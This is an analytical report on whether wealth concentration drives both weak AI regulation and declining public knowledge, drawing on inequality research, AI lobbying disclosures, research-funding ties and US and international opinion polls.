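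The nearest equivalent for the quality of government is research on corruption. *A Comparative Study of Inequality and Corruption* (You and Khagram, 2005) covered 129 countries and found more corruption where incomes were more unequal, again with a stronger link in democracies. However, corruption is only one possible reason a government might write weak AI rules.

Rau and Stokes (2024), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, studied democratic erosion, in which elected leaders weaken the institutions that limit their power. They identified 23 periods of erosion across 92 countries from 1995 to 2020. Their main measure was again income inequality after taxes and benefits. Using inequality alone, their model estimates a 4% chance that a country as equal as Sweden is in a period of erosion in any given year, compared with 8.4% for one as unequal as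 the United States and 31% for one as unequal as South Africa, the most unequal democracy in the data. The link remained when they compared each country with itself over time.

Rau and Stokes also tested wealth, and found that the share owned by the richest 1% predicted erosion marginally better than any of their other measures. This result is some of the best international evidence that wealth concentration matters, but it does not show that wealth matters separately from income, because countries that are unequal in one are often unequal in the other.

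Their definition of erosion requires a decline in two kinds of accountability. One covers courts and legislatures, and the other covers elections and civil society, including censorship and the harassment of journalists. The outcome therefore involves both state institutions and the public's sources of information, which a test of the common cause should include. But combining the two kinds of accountability makes it impossible to tell whether inequality damages each one, and neither measures how well a government regulates companies or how much people know.

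The mechanism may also have little to do with rich people buying policy. Rau and Stokes think that unequal societies become resentful and polarised, which makes voters more willing to support leaders who attack institutions. Evo Morales in Bolivia and Rafael Correa in Ecuador both weakened democracy from the left, and incomes became more equal while they were in office. Rich people trying to buy policy are unlikely to have chosen either of them. Inequality could damage regulators this way even if no billionaire lobbied, in which case limits on lobbying would not help much.

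Schechtl (2025) measured wealth directly and compared the 50 American states, which share a constitution and a national economy. When wealth inequality rose within a state, its score on an index of democracy tended to fall. The link was strongest for the shares of wealth held by the top 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. Where wealth inequality was rising, Republican gains in the state legislature were also associated with a decline in democracy, so party politics may be part of the explanation. A state's richest residents can also spend money on politics in other states, so the wealth held within a state only roughly measures the money available to influence its politics.

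### Trust and conspiracy beliefs

People in countries with more equal incomes tend to trust each other more, a pattern that Rothstein and Uslaner (2005) discussed in *All for All*. Rau and Stokes cite research that links a 50-year fall in Americans' confidence in political institutions to polarisation, and polarisation to income inequality. But low trust is not the same as a decline in public knowledge, since someone who distrusts a corrupt ministry may be better informed than someone who trusts it.

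Conspiracy beliefs are more relevant to public knowledge, because many of them are false. Salvador Casara, Suitner and Jetten (2022), in *The impact of economic inequality on conspiracy beliefs*, found that they were more common in countries with more unequal incomes. In experiments, people presented with high inequality were also more likely to accept conspiracy theories than those presented with low inequality, apparently because high inequality made them feel that society was breaking down. Inequality could therefore lead to false beliefs even if the rich owned no newspapers. However, the experiments changed people's impression of inequality for a few minutes, which is very different from living with it for decades. The beliefs also made people more willing to act together against inequality, so they would not necessarily benefit the rich.

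People can be wrong to believe that the rich control everything. Enns worries that headlines based on Gilens and Page's work, such as "Rich people rule!", have discouraged people from voting or pushed them towards populists.

### How strong a correlation to expect

If wealth concentration is a common cause of bad regulation and poor public knowledge, how closely the two go together should depend on the size of its effects. Suppose it has a standardised effect of 0.4 on bad regulation and 0.3 on poor public knowledge. A country one standard deviation above average in wealth concentration would then typically be 0.4 standard deviations above average in bad regulation and 0.3 above average in poor public knowledge. These numbers are invented, but they are fairly large for social science.

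If nothing else links the two outcomes, their correlation is the product of the two effects:

0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12

The correlation between the two outcomes is low, at 0.12, because wealth explains only 16% of the variation in regulatory failure and 9% of the variation in epistemic decline. These shares are the squares of wealth's effects on each outcome. The rest of the variation comes from unrelated causes, which weaken the correlation. A researcher would need about 540 countries to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation this small, and there are fewer than 200.

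Now suppose that epistemic decline also worsens regulation, with an effect of 0.3. Wealth then harms regulation both directly and through the public, as in the causal diagram:

total effect of wealth on regulatory failure = 0.4 + (0.3 × 0.3) = 0.49

The correlation between the outcomes also rises, because one now causes the other:

correlation = 0.3 + (0.4 × 0.3) = 0.42

About 40 countries would be enough to detect a correlation of 0.42 between public knowledge and AI regulation. But 0.30 of that comes from the effect of public knowledge on regulation, and only 0.12 from wealth concentration as a shared cause. Among countries with the same wealth concentration, the correlation would fall only to about 0.33. Finding that countries with poorly informed publics have weak AI regulation would therefore be weak evidence that concentrated wealth causes both.

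The correlation could even be negative. If misinformation led the public to demand stricter AI rules, the effect of epistemic decline on regulatory failure might be −0.3. The correlation would then be −0.3 + 0.12 = −0.18, even though wealth would still be damaging both regulation and knowledge. A correlation of 0.42 could also arise if wealth had no effect and some other factor, such as polarisation, had an effect of 0.65 on each outcome (0.65 × 0.65 ≈ 0.42). Researchers therefore have to measure wealth and the main alternative causes in the same places, and preferably follow them over time.

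### Other explanations for both declines

The best-documented rival explanation for declining public knowledge is that newspapers lost their advertising. Craigslist, a website where most advertisements are free, opened in different American cities at different times, and it did the most harm to newspapers that relied heavily on classified ads. *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers* (Djourelova, Durante and Martin, 2024) uses these differences as a natural experiment. After Craigslist arrived, newspapers that relied more on classified ads cut more newsroom staff, especially editors covering politics, and published less political news. They lost readers, and voters became more likely to support the same party for every office.

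Craigslist would have taken the same revenue from newspapers in a country where wealth was equally distributed. The Craigslist case is also stronger evidence of cause and effect than any of the comparisons between countries. But the lost revenue mainly explains the decline in public knowledge, and could affect regulation only by leaving the public less informed. It may also make newspapers cheaper for a rich person to buy, so concentrated wealth could do more harm than it otherwise would.

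Party polarisation is a rival explanation for both outcomes. In Rau and Stokes' data, a model that uses only a country's polarisation and the year correctly distinguishes an eroding democracy from a stable one 83% of the time. Adding income inequality raises this to 88%, so inequality seems to add predictive information beyond polarisation.

Polarisation is difficult to handle in such a model. If it arises independently of inequality, researchers should hold it constant to get a fair estimate of inequality's effect. But if inequality causes polarisation, as Rau and Stokes think likely, holding it constant removes part of that effect. Both may be partly true, in which case the estimates with and without polarisation held constant give a rough range for the effect.

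The speed of AI development is another possible common cause. A legislature may take years to write a law about systems that companies replace within months, and a voter who learned what AI could do last year may be wrong about it now. If speed is the cause, both problems should appear in every country, including those with little concentrated wealth, but not in slower-moving subjects such as food safety. If unequal countries also regulate food badly, the speed of AI cannot be the whole explanation.

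Competition with China gives officials a reason to avoid strict AI rules even if no company lobbies them. It does not obviously make the public less informed, so it is an alternative to concentrated wealth only as an explanation for weak regulation. Officials' concern about China is hard to distinguish from the influence of money, because companies that oppose regulation can also cite competition with China. If officials resisted rules that slow AI development but accepted rules that cost companies money without slowing it, such as requirements to better protect AI models from theft, that would be one sign that security concerns motivate them.

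Low public-sector pay could weaken regulation without regulatory capture, since a government that pays engineers much less than AI companies do will struggle to hire them. This explanation is only partly independent of wealth, because companies can offer such high pay when investors expect them to become extremely valuable, and rich people who campaign for lower taxes may leave governments with less to spend on salaries. But it is unusually easy to test, because a government could raise pay for a few hundred specialists without changing the distribution of wealth.

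### Countries that do not fit

Exceptions can show whether weak AI regulation and declining public knowledge go together and which other causes matter, but they cannot by themselves refute a claim about averages. With a total effect of 0.49, about a third of the countries with above-average wealth concentration would still regulate AI better than average.

Sweden shows why the choice of measure matters. Its incomes are among the more equal in the world, but its wealth is highly concentrated. Rau and Stokes note that Swedish leaders do not attack the press or the other branches of government, and that public confidence in state institutions remains high. Sweden therefore supports the claim if inequality is measured by income, but is an exception if it is measured by wealth. Generous public services or strong unions may protect Sweden from the effects of large fortunes, or income inequality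 may do more harm than wealth concentration.

Hungary has more equal incomes than the United States, yet under Viktor Orbán it became a standard example of media capture and democratic erosion. The money behind the media capture came largely from the state, not from existing private fortunes.

In Singapore, the two outcomes do not occur together. The country has fairly unequal incomes and a tightly controlled press, but international ratings place its regulators among the most effective in the world. It also pays senior officials very well, which fits the explanation based on public-sector pay. A single cause that always weakened both regulation and public knowledge would not easily explain Singapore, though a theory of how money influences voters may not apply to a country that one party has governed since 1959.

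American history contains exceptions too. Congress passed the Pure Food and Drug Act in 1906 and created the Securities and Exchange Commission in 1934, both at times when wealth was highly concentrated. Food safety scandals and the stock market crash had made these subjects hard to ignore, so the reforms are consistent with Culpepper's account of business power. The oil import quotas that Stigler criticised began in 1959, when wealth was more evenly spread. Krugman thinks America would have coped better with AI in that period, but its regulators were already favouring oil refiners.

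## Records of AI industry lobbying, comments and research funding

Lobbying reports, comments on proposed rules and the funding notes in research papers are public and more detailed than country statistics, which are too coarse to show AI companies trying to influence particular officials.

### What lobbyists have to disclose

Under the US Lobbying Disclosure Act, companies and lobbying firms report every quarter how much they spent on federal lobbying, who did it, which subjects they raised, and which agencies or houses of Congress they contacted. They don't have to report how much they spent on each subject, which officials they met or what they asked for. A person who spends less than a fifth of their working time for a client on lobbying doesn't count as that client's lobbyist. The law also doesn't require them to report advertising aimed at voters or written comments on proposed rules.

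Organisations in the European Union's Transparency Register estimate their lobbying costs for a whole year and report them as a range, so the register does not show how spending changes from quarter to quarter. But senior European Commission officials may meet only registered lobbyists, and the Commission publishes the date and subject of each meeting, which American lobbying reports do not include.

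Even US federal lobbying spending is hard to total, because a company that hires an outside firm should include the fee in its own report, and the firm reports the same fee again. Adding up every report gives $6.16 billion for 2025. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* counts only the larger of the two figures for each organisation, which gives $5.33 billion, up 16% from 2024.

Some of the industry's influence does not appear in lobbying reports. Data centre companies take part in member discussions of the rules at PJM, which runs the electricity market in 13 states and Washington, DC. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) found in *Generative Influence* that a former chairman of the federal energy regulator has a consulting firm that represents these companies in the discussions. None of that work counts as lobbying under the Act.

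### How much AI lobbying there is

Tanglis and O'Grady of Public Citizen, a consumer group that favours regulating AI, searched federal lobbying reports for mentions of AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles. In 2025, 3,570 lobbyists reported working on at least one of these. They made up 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. Many had several clients, and in 82% of lobbyist-client pairs the client was a corporation or a corporate trade group. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55.

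This count includes any lobbyist who mentioned AI even once in a year, even if the rest of their work was about taxes. The search misses people who wrote "energy infrastructure" when they meant data centres.

OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics, counted 774 organisations that lobbied on AI in 2025, more than five times as many as in 2020 (republished as Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*). Public Citizen's broader search found 1,024 organisations in 2025, about three times the 315 it found for 2020. Part of the increase is probably a change in vocabulary, as OpenSecrets notes that companies have relabelled existing analytics and targeting systems as AI. One Lockheed Martin report lists AI alongside hypersonic missiles and the F-35 fighter, and the company was presumably seeking government sales rather than trying to avoid regulation.

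AI developers' own lobbying spending is growing fast from a low base. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million in the second quarter of 2026, both records. Anthropic's spending had more than doubled in a year. Older technology companies spend more, but their spending has not grown much. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million in the first half of the year, roughly as in earlier years, according to *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, digi.no's Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, more than any other big technology company.

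OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 23% more than in the second, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Stan's figures for the same three companies add up to $4.4 million. The two counts may treat outside firms' fees differently. If POGO counted the same way in both quarters, its growth rate is safer to use than its total.

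Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) found that Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI together had 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

### Compared with revenue and with regulators' budgets

Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in revenue in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). At that rate, it took in $7.5 million, the whole quarter's lobbying bill for all three companies by POGO's count, in just under an hour. Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter, but it could clearly afford to spend more on lobbying. Its low spending is another example of Tullock's puzzle, in an industry with even more at stake than most.

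The bodies that oversee AI have small budgets compared with the industry's resources. In 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models and is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent roughly $18 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices consumer protection and competition across most of the economy, had about $426 million in fiscal year 2024, less than Anthropic now takes in over three days.

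These ratios show how large the gap in resources is when governments compete with AI companies for engineers or face them in court. They are poor evidence of capture, since lobbyists do not use up an agency's budget.

Lobbying totals are also weak evidence about personal wealth. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, but Microsoft, which has no controlling owner, still spent $10.1 million on lobbying in 2025.

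### Counting capture in the news

Much of what companies do to gain influence appears in no official record. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, looked for it in news articles. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss reports about AI regulation. From these discussions and earlier research, the team drew up a list of 27 "mechanisms" of capture in five categories:

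- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying, private meetings and political donations
- conflicts of interest, such as officials moving to companies they used to regulate
- market influence, such as setting technical standards without other affected groups
- elusion of law, such as ignoring a law or retaliating against whistleblowers
- influence over knowledge and debate, such as funding research, exaggerating what AI can do or playing down its risks

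Two researchers separately read each of 100 articles, then settled their disagreements together. They found 249 instances of capture mechanisms, most commonly influence over knowledge and debate, followed by elusion of law. In 49 articles they also found arguments that served to justify capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or amounts to red tape (15).

The team drew 25 of the 100 articles from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around four events: the 2023 AI summit in Britain, the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act, the 2024 summit in South Korea and the 2025 summit in Paris. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes all 100 as coming from around these events, which obscures the difference between the two sets.

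| | 25 articles from the forum | 75 Reuters articles |
|---|---|---|
| Instances per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles with lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles with a revolving door | 24% | 5% |
| Articles with no capture | 0% | 15% |

People who study capture tend to share articles about it, so the Reuters column is the better guide to ordinary news. But it is also biased, because reporters cover the public statements companies make at summits and final negotiations, while lobbying over a technical standard in a quiet month seldom makes the news. Only about two of the Reuters articles mentioned lobbying, although Public Citizen counted thousands of AI lobbyists in the same period. The event-based sample therefore probably overstates public argument and understates private contact.

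The labels also count a company that publicly complains about unfair rules as "playing victim", even if the rules are unfair. A charity campaigning against data centres might also lobby, hold private meetings, fund research and run advertisements. Birhane and colleagues did not apply their list to such groups, so nobody can tell whether 249 instances is a large number. Some of the instances also fall outside the usual definition of regulatory capture. Breaking copyright law, for example, is not capture unless the company's influence is the reason nobody enforces the law.

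Readers can also disagree about which mechanisms apply to an article. Before discussion, the two annotators had chosen identical mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, so a different pair might have reached a different total.

Birhane and colleagues say their study does not measure how much capture occurs or whether it changed any rule. They still urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, but they did not collect the evidence needed to justify this. Their list is more useful for showing investigators where to look, especially for mechanisms that do not appear in lobbying reports.

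### The evidence companies give regulators

Information capture should be visible in the comments companies send to agencies. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected comments on 40 federal dockets, which are files for proposed rules or requests for information. They removed duplicates and comments shorter than two pages, which were mostly letters from individuals, leaving 2,664 comments. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

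Longer comments cite more, so the researchers compared comments of equal length. Leaving aside differences between individual organisations and dockets, their model is

expected citations = 4.01 × group ratio × (length / typical length)^1.26

where 4.01 is the number for a business comment of typical length.

| Who wrote the comment | Group ratio | Citations at typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |
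| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Civil society group | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |

Businesses mostly cited websites. In documents of the same length, universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did, and civil society groups cited more than three times as many. Businesses were not unusually likely to cite their own work. 38 organisations, including companies, universities and charities, produced 55% of all self-citations.

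This counts against one version of information capture, in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical references that nobody else can match. But the comparison assumes comments of equal length. Under the formula, doubling a comment's length multiplies its citations by 2.4, so a business could match a university by writing twice as much. Businesses also submitted 709 comments, more than any other group.

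A citation also points to something other people can look up, but an AI company's most valuable information may be about its own unreleased models, for which it cannot cite a public source. A regulator who depends on a company's private test results is in a weak position even if the company's comment contains no references. Tran and colleagues' measure would record such a comment as supplying little evidence.

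In comments of the same length, trade associations cited more than three times as much law as individual businesses did. Tran and colleagues interpret this as a division of labour, in which companies leave the citing to their associations. Given the earlier finding that charities comment alongside their corporate donors, some of the civil society evidence in these dockets could also come from groups that AI companies fund, but nobody has yet matched the comments to grants.

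Tran and colleagues could not measure the effect on regulators, partly because many of the dockets have not led to a rule. They cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often mention a comment to show a court that they considered it. This practice also weakens the evidence, described earlier, that regulators respond to companies whose grantees comment alongside them, because that evidence relied partly on how often agencies cited the company.

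### Who pays for the research

Companies can influence what research exists to be cited. In 1954 American tobacco companies set up a committee that went on to fund genuine science, much of it about causes of disease other than smoking. Fossil fuel companies have sponsored universities, sat on academic boards and advised on courses, according to research that Birhane and colleagues cite. An industry can benefit from such involvement without falsifying results, by funding work on some questions and leaving others to researchers with less money.

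The share of AI research that companies fund depends heavily on how funding is defined. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) uses the acknowledgements in about 50,000 papers from ten leading conferences. Fewer than 2% acknowledged industry funding in 2015. The share reached 11% in 2020 and fell to 9% in 2022, the last year in the data. Public and non-profit bodies funded about half of the papers between 2018 and 2022. But the paper also cites a study of papers on AI's ethical and social effects, which found that 59% had at least one author with financial ties to a big technology company.

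Counts based on acknowledgements are minimums, since researchers may leave funders out and a company's own staff have little reason to acknowledge their employer. The fall after 2020 may mean only that companies began publishing more on their own websites. Among industry-funded papers, 12% were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with public or non-profit funding. The industry-funded papers may simply have been better, because companies have more computing power.

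The best evidence on undisclosed industry ties comes from research on social media. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for links to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Of these articles, 49% had an author with a tie recent enough to fall under the journal's disclosure rules, but only 20% disclosed a tie anywhere in the article. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42% had one of these ties. About a third of the articles with an academic editor had an editor with industry ties, and the journals disclosed none of those ties.

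"Tie" has a broad meaning here. The most common tie was past research collaboration with a company's employees, which counted even if the new article was about a different company's platform. But public records showed only 14% of the years of company funding that editors listed on their own CVs, so the true number of ties could be much higher.

The study found that industry-linked articles were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and scarce in research on how platforms work. This pattern would suit companies that prefer to blame users, but it could also arise because companies share data more readily for some projects than for others. The study did not test whether the industry-linked articles were wrong. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), by the same researchers, points out that journals often publish companies' studies without the ethics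 approval that university scientists need, so independent scientists cannot repeat some of them.

The 295 articles appeared in 745 policy documents and 15,708 news stories, and those with industry ties received about twice as much attention on average. Money spent on research could therefore affect both regulation and public knowledge, as the common-cause claim requires. But the evidence so far concerns who is connected to whom and what they study, and nobody has shown that these ties led readers or regulators to believe something false.

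Large fortunes also fund criticism of the industry. The funders of Birhane's laboratory include the MacArthur Foundation and two organisations linked to Pierre Omidyar, the billionaire founder of eBay. If wealth became less concentrated, companies might have less influence over research, but some of their best-funded critics would lose money.

### Why spending is a poor measure of influence

Tanglis and O'Grady write that the surge in lobbying has "effectively throttled" federal regulation of AI, but this is hard to establish. Their own figures show that AI lobbying was low and flat from 2020 to 2022, yet Congress passed no major law regulating AI companies in those years. Something other than the surge must explain that inaction, and it may explain some of the later inaction too.

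Lobbying can also be a response to the threat of regulation. According to POGO, members of Congress had introduced at least 99 AI bills in the current session by October 2026, about half of them meant to reduce harms. If bills attract lobbyists, spending will be highest when lawmakers are most active, and a simple comparison over time could make lobbying seem to promote regulation.

The totals also combine spending by companies that want different things. POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety group, told it that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic and OpenAI both reported lobbying on cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement. Their reports do not show where they disagreed, or how much of the lobbying was aimed at winning contracts.

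Iowa requires lobbyists to declare whether they support or oppose each bill. If federal records included the same information, researchers could see which side each company took and compare successive drafts to find out whose requests got into the text.

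## Surveys of the public and interviews with experts

Half of the common-cause claim is that concentrated wealth leaves the public less informed. The first thing to check is whether public knowledge is declining, before asking whether wealth is to blame.

### Is public knowledge declining?

Trust in news has fallen in the United States. In Gallup's polls, 72% of adults in 1976 had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in newspapers, television and radio to report the news fully, accurately and fairly. By 2025 only 28% did. Polarisation probably explains much of the fall, since 51% of Democrats but only 8% of Republicans now trust the news media.

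Low trust in the news does not necessarily mean that the public is poorly informed. In the Reuters Institute's international surveys, about two-thirds of Finns trust most news, compared with about a fifth of Hungarians. Hungarians' distrust may have been justified after years of media capture under Orbán.

Americans' knowledge of political facts has stayed roughly the same. The political scientists Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter compared surveys from the 1940s to the early 1990s and found little overall change. In Pew surveys, the share of Americans who could name the vice president fell from 74% in 1989 to 69% in 2007, while the share who knew which party controlled the House rose from 68% to 76%. In a yearly civics survey by the University of Pennsylvania, 26% could name all three branches of government in 2016 and 65% could in 2024, although the 2024 survey was mostly online, where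 people can look up the answer.

The public's knowledge stayed flat even though more Americans had been to university by the end of these survey series than at the start, which is a little disappointing. Something may have offset the benefit of education. It could be concentrated wealth, but it could also be the spread of cable television, which let people who dislike news watch something else.

Whether belief in false claims has grown depends on the claim. Joseph Uscinski and colleagues compared polls on dozens of conspiracy theories over time and found no general increase in belief. But Gallup found that the share of Americans who believe vaccines cause autism rose from 6% in 2015 to 13% in 2024. About half were unsure in both years.

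Nobody has tracked over a long period how well people can tell reliable sources from unreliable ones. Jan Pfänder and Sacha Altay combined experiments on about 194,000 people in 40 countries and found that people generally rated true news as more accurate than false news. People mistakenly doubted true stories more often than they mistakenly believed false ones. The experiments don't show whether this ability is getting worse.

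The evidence for a general decline in American public knowledge is therefore weak. Concentrated wealth could still have held back an improvement, but that is harder to show than a decline.

### What Americans say about AI

Polls about AI mostly measure attitudes. In September 2026 AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow". Among Democrats, 76% said "too fast", compared with 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

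Most Americans still say AI is advancing too quickly when they are allowed to answer "not sure". In February, 63% chose "too quickly" and 16% chose "not sure" in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Most of the people who were unsure seem to be those who would otherwise have said the pace was right or too slow.

Wording matters much more for questions about extinction. In September, Quinnipiac University asked adults, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" The widely quoted 73% combines the 38% who were very concerned and the 35% who were somewhat concerned (Quinnipiac University, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Because the question includes both "could" and "potentially", a person who thinks extinction very unlikely can still reasonably be somewhat concerned. When 3,008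 registered voters were asked in May and June whether extinction was likely, 27% said it was (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026).

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys from 2026 to see how much the choice of question affects the general picture. All five used random samples, unlike online polls that anyone can join. Some of the percentages in the table come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* and from Semafor's report on the Gallup survey.

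| Pollster and month | Adults | What people judged | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | 3,488 | Whether AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited | 52% | 9% |
| Gallup, May | 3,270 | Whether AI does more harm or more good | nearly 40% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac, March | 1,397 | Whether AI will do more harm or more good in their daily lives | 55% | 34% |
| Annenberg, June–July | 1,320 | AI's effect on the country over the next decade | 42% | 17% |
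| Ipsos, October | 2,545 | Whether AI is good or bad for society (strongest answers only) | 17% | 2% |

The positive share ranges from 9% to 34%, largely because Pew and Gallup offered a middle answer that many people chose. But in all five surveys, more people are negative than positive.

Most of the increase in concern about AI happened between 2022 and 2023. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that the share who are more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT came out. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since. In Gallup's series, by contrast, attitudes improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, a change that Gallup (2026) calls "especially pronounced" among young adults. Before trying to explain a recent shift in opinion, it is worth checking that it appears in more than one series.

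### Attitudes in other countries

Outside the United States, opinion is more mixed. Ipsos asks people in 32 countries whether products and services that use AI make them nervous and, separately, excited. On average 50% are nervous, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*, and in Britain 62% are nervous while 29% are excited. Across all the countries, the two feelings are almost equally common, and Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) notes that people often have both. Ipsos recruits people online, so its samples in poorer countries lean towards educated, urban people.

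Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). In Pew Research Center's international survey, only 16% of people in the median country were more excited than concerned about AI, and the share was no higher than three in ten in any country. These results are compatible if many people feel positive about AI but are at least as worried about it.

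*Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that wealthy countries where many people use AI daily tend to be the most fearful of it, a pattern Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". The United States is among the most worried countries in Pew's survey and is home to most of the largest AI fortunes. If those fortunes bought favourable opinion, the effect should be easiest to see there.

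### Does this refute the claim?

In the September Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. This is strong evidence that wealthy owners don't control what the public thinks about AI, because if they did, opinion should favour the industry. It is much weaker evidence that they have no influence. The Fox News studies found effects of less than a percentage point on votes, and an effect that small would not be noticeable next to a gap of 52% to 9%. Opinion might also have been even more hostile without the industry's efforts.

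Schneier and Sanders would say that the industry is partly responsible for the fear of powerful AI. Company leaders warn about the dangers, and Ortutay and Sanders note that some have called for a slowdown. But if companies have been trying to make people worry about runaway machines instead of about who uses them, they have had limited success. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents.

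People may be wary of AI and still be badly informed about it. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked people in March how much they felt they knew about AI. Only 14% said a great deal and 31% a good amount, while 34% said just some and 19% hardly anything. The top two answers total 45%, compared with 47% in April 2025, so people did not feel better informed after a year of heavy news coverage. They might still have learned a lot, while also discovering how much they didn't know. *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of opinion research, finds that familiarity with AI is rising but uneven.

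Tests of what people know about AI would be more useful, but pollsters rarely run them. The Pew researcher Eileen Yam told 80,000 Hours, which publishes a podcast on global problems, that surveys of the general public cover high-level attitudes and leave out terms such as "algorithmic bias". Even so, about a fifth of people answer "not sure" to some questions. In surveys by Research!America (2026), a group that campaigns for medical research, the share of Americans who see AI as a risk rose between 2020 and 2026. The group connects this rise with the public learning more about AI. However, something else, such as news coverage, may have increased both knowledge and concern without the knowledge causing the concern.

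### Concerned but not paying attention

The most serious reply is that money may affect which issues people think about more than it affects their opinions on those issues. In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely and left AI out of their top two, so roughly 2% thought it was likely and included AI. This means only about a third of the voters who prioritised AI thought it likely to cause extinction, which, given rounding, is hardly different from the 27% among all voters. Fear of extinction does not seem to be the main reason people prioritise AI.

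AI regulation can stay weak even when the public wants more of it, partly because voters give the issue low priority. Annenberg found that 65% of Americans thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, but politicians can ignore that demand if it does not decide votes. Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reported that 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. However, people who express this preference when a pollster raises the subject may give it little weight compared with the cost of living.

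People may also doubt that their vote would help. Labow reports that 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI. In a Fox News poll, 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, a figure that has changed little since 2023. By contrast, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that people in Southeast Asia are the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it.

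None of this proves that rich people kept AI off the agenda. New and technical subjects usually matter little to most voters at first, because voters have other concerns. Jain's poll also came before the autumn, when data centres became prominent in major election campaigns and some voters faced ballot measures on them. Any attempt by owners to suppress the issue was therefore not working very well by October.

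### How insiders thought capture would work

Most lobbying is invisible to ordinary voters, but people who work on policy can see some of it. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not contact anyone then working for a company that developed general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

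| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | An example interviewees gave |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Arguing that regulation would lose a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university laboratories that need computing power |
| Managing information | 9 | Disclosing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
| Status | 7 | Officials wanting to be close to a "cool tech CEO" |
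| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles or co-hosting media events |

Agenda-setting came first, which supports the idea that influence works partly by shaping what people discuss. One interviewee said companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they have more data than anyone else. Another said companies' voluntary safety policies set the agenda for regulation. The interviewees agreed less about the media, and two pointed out that some outlets are strongly hostile to technology companies.

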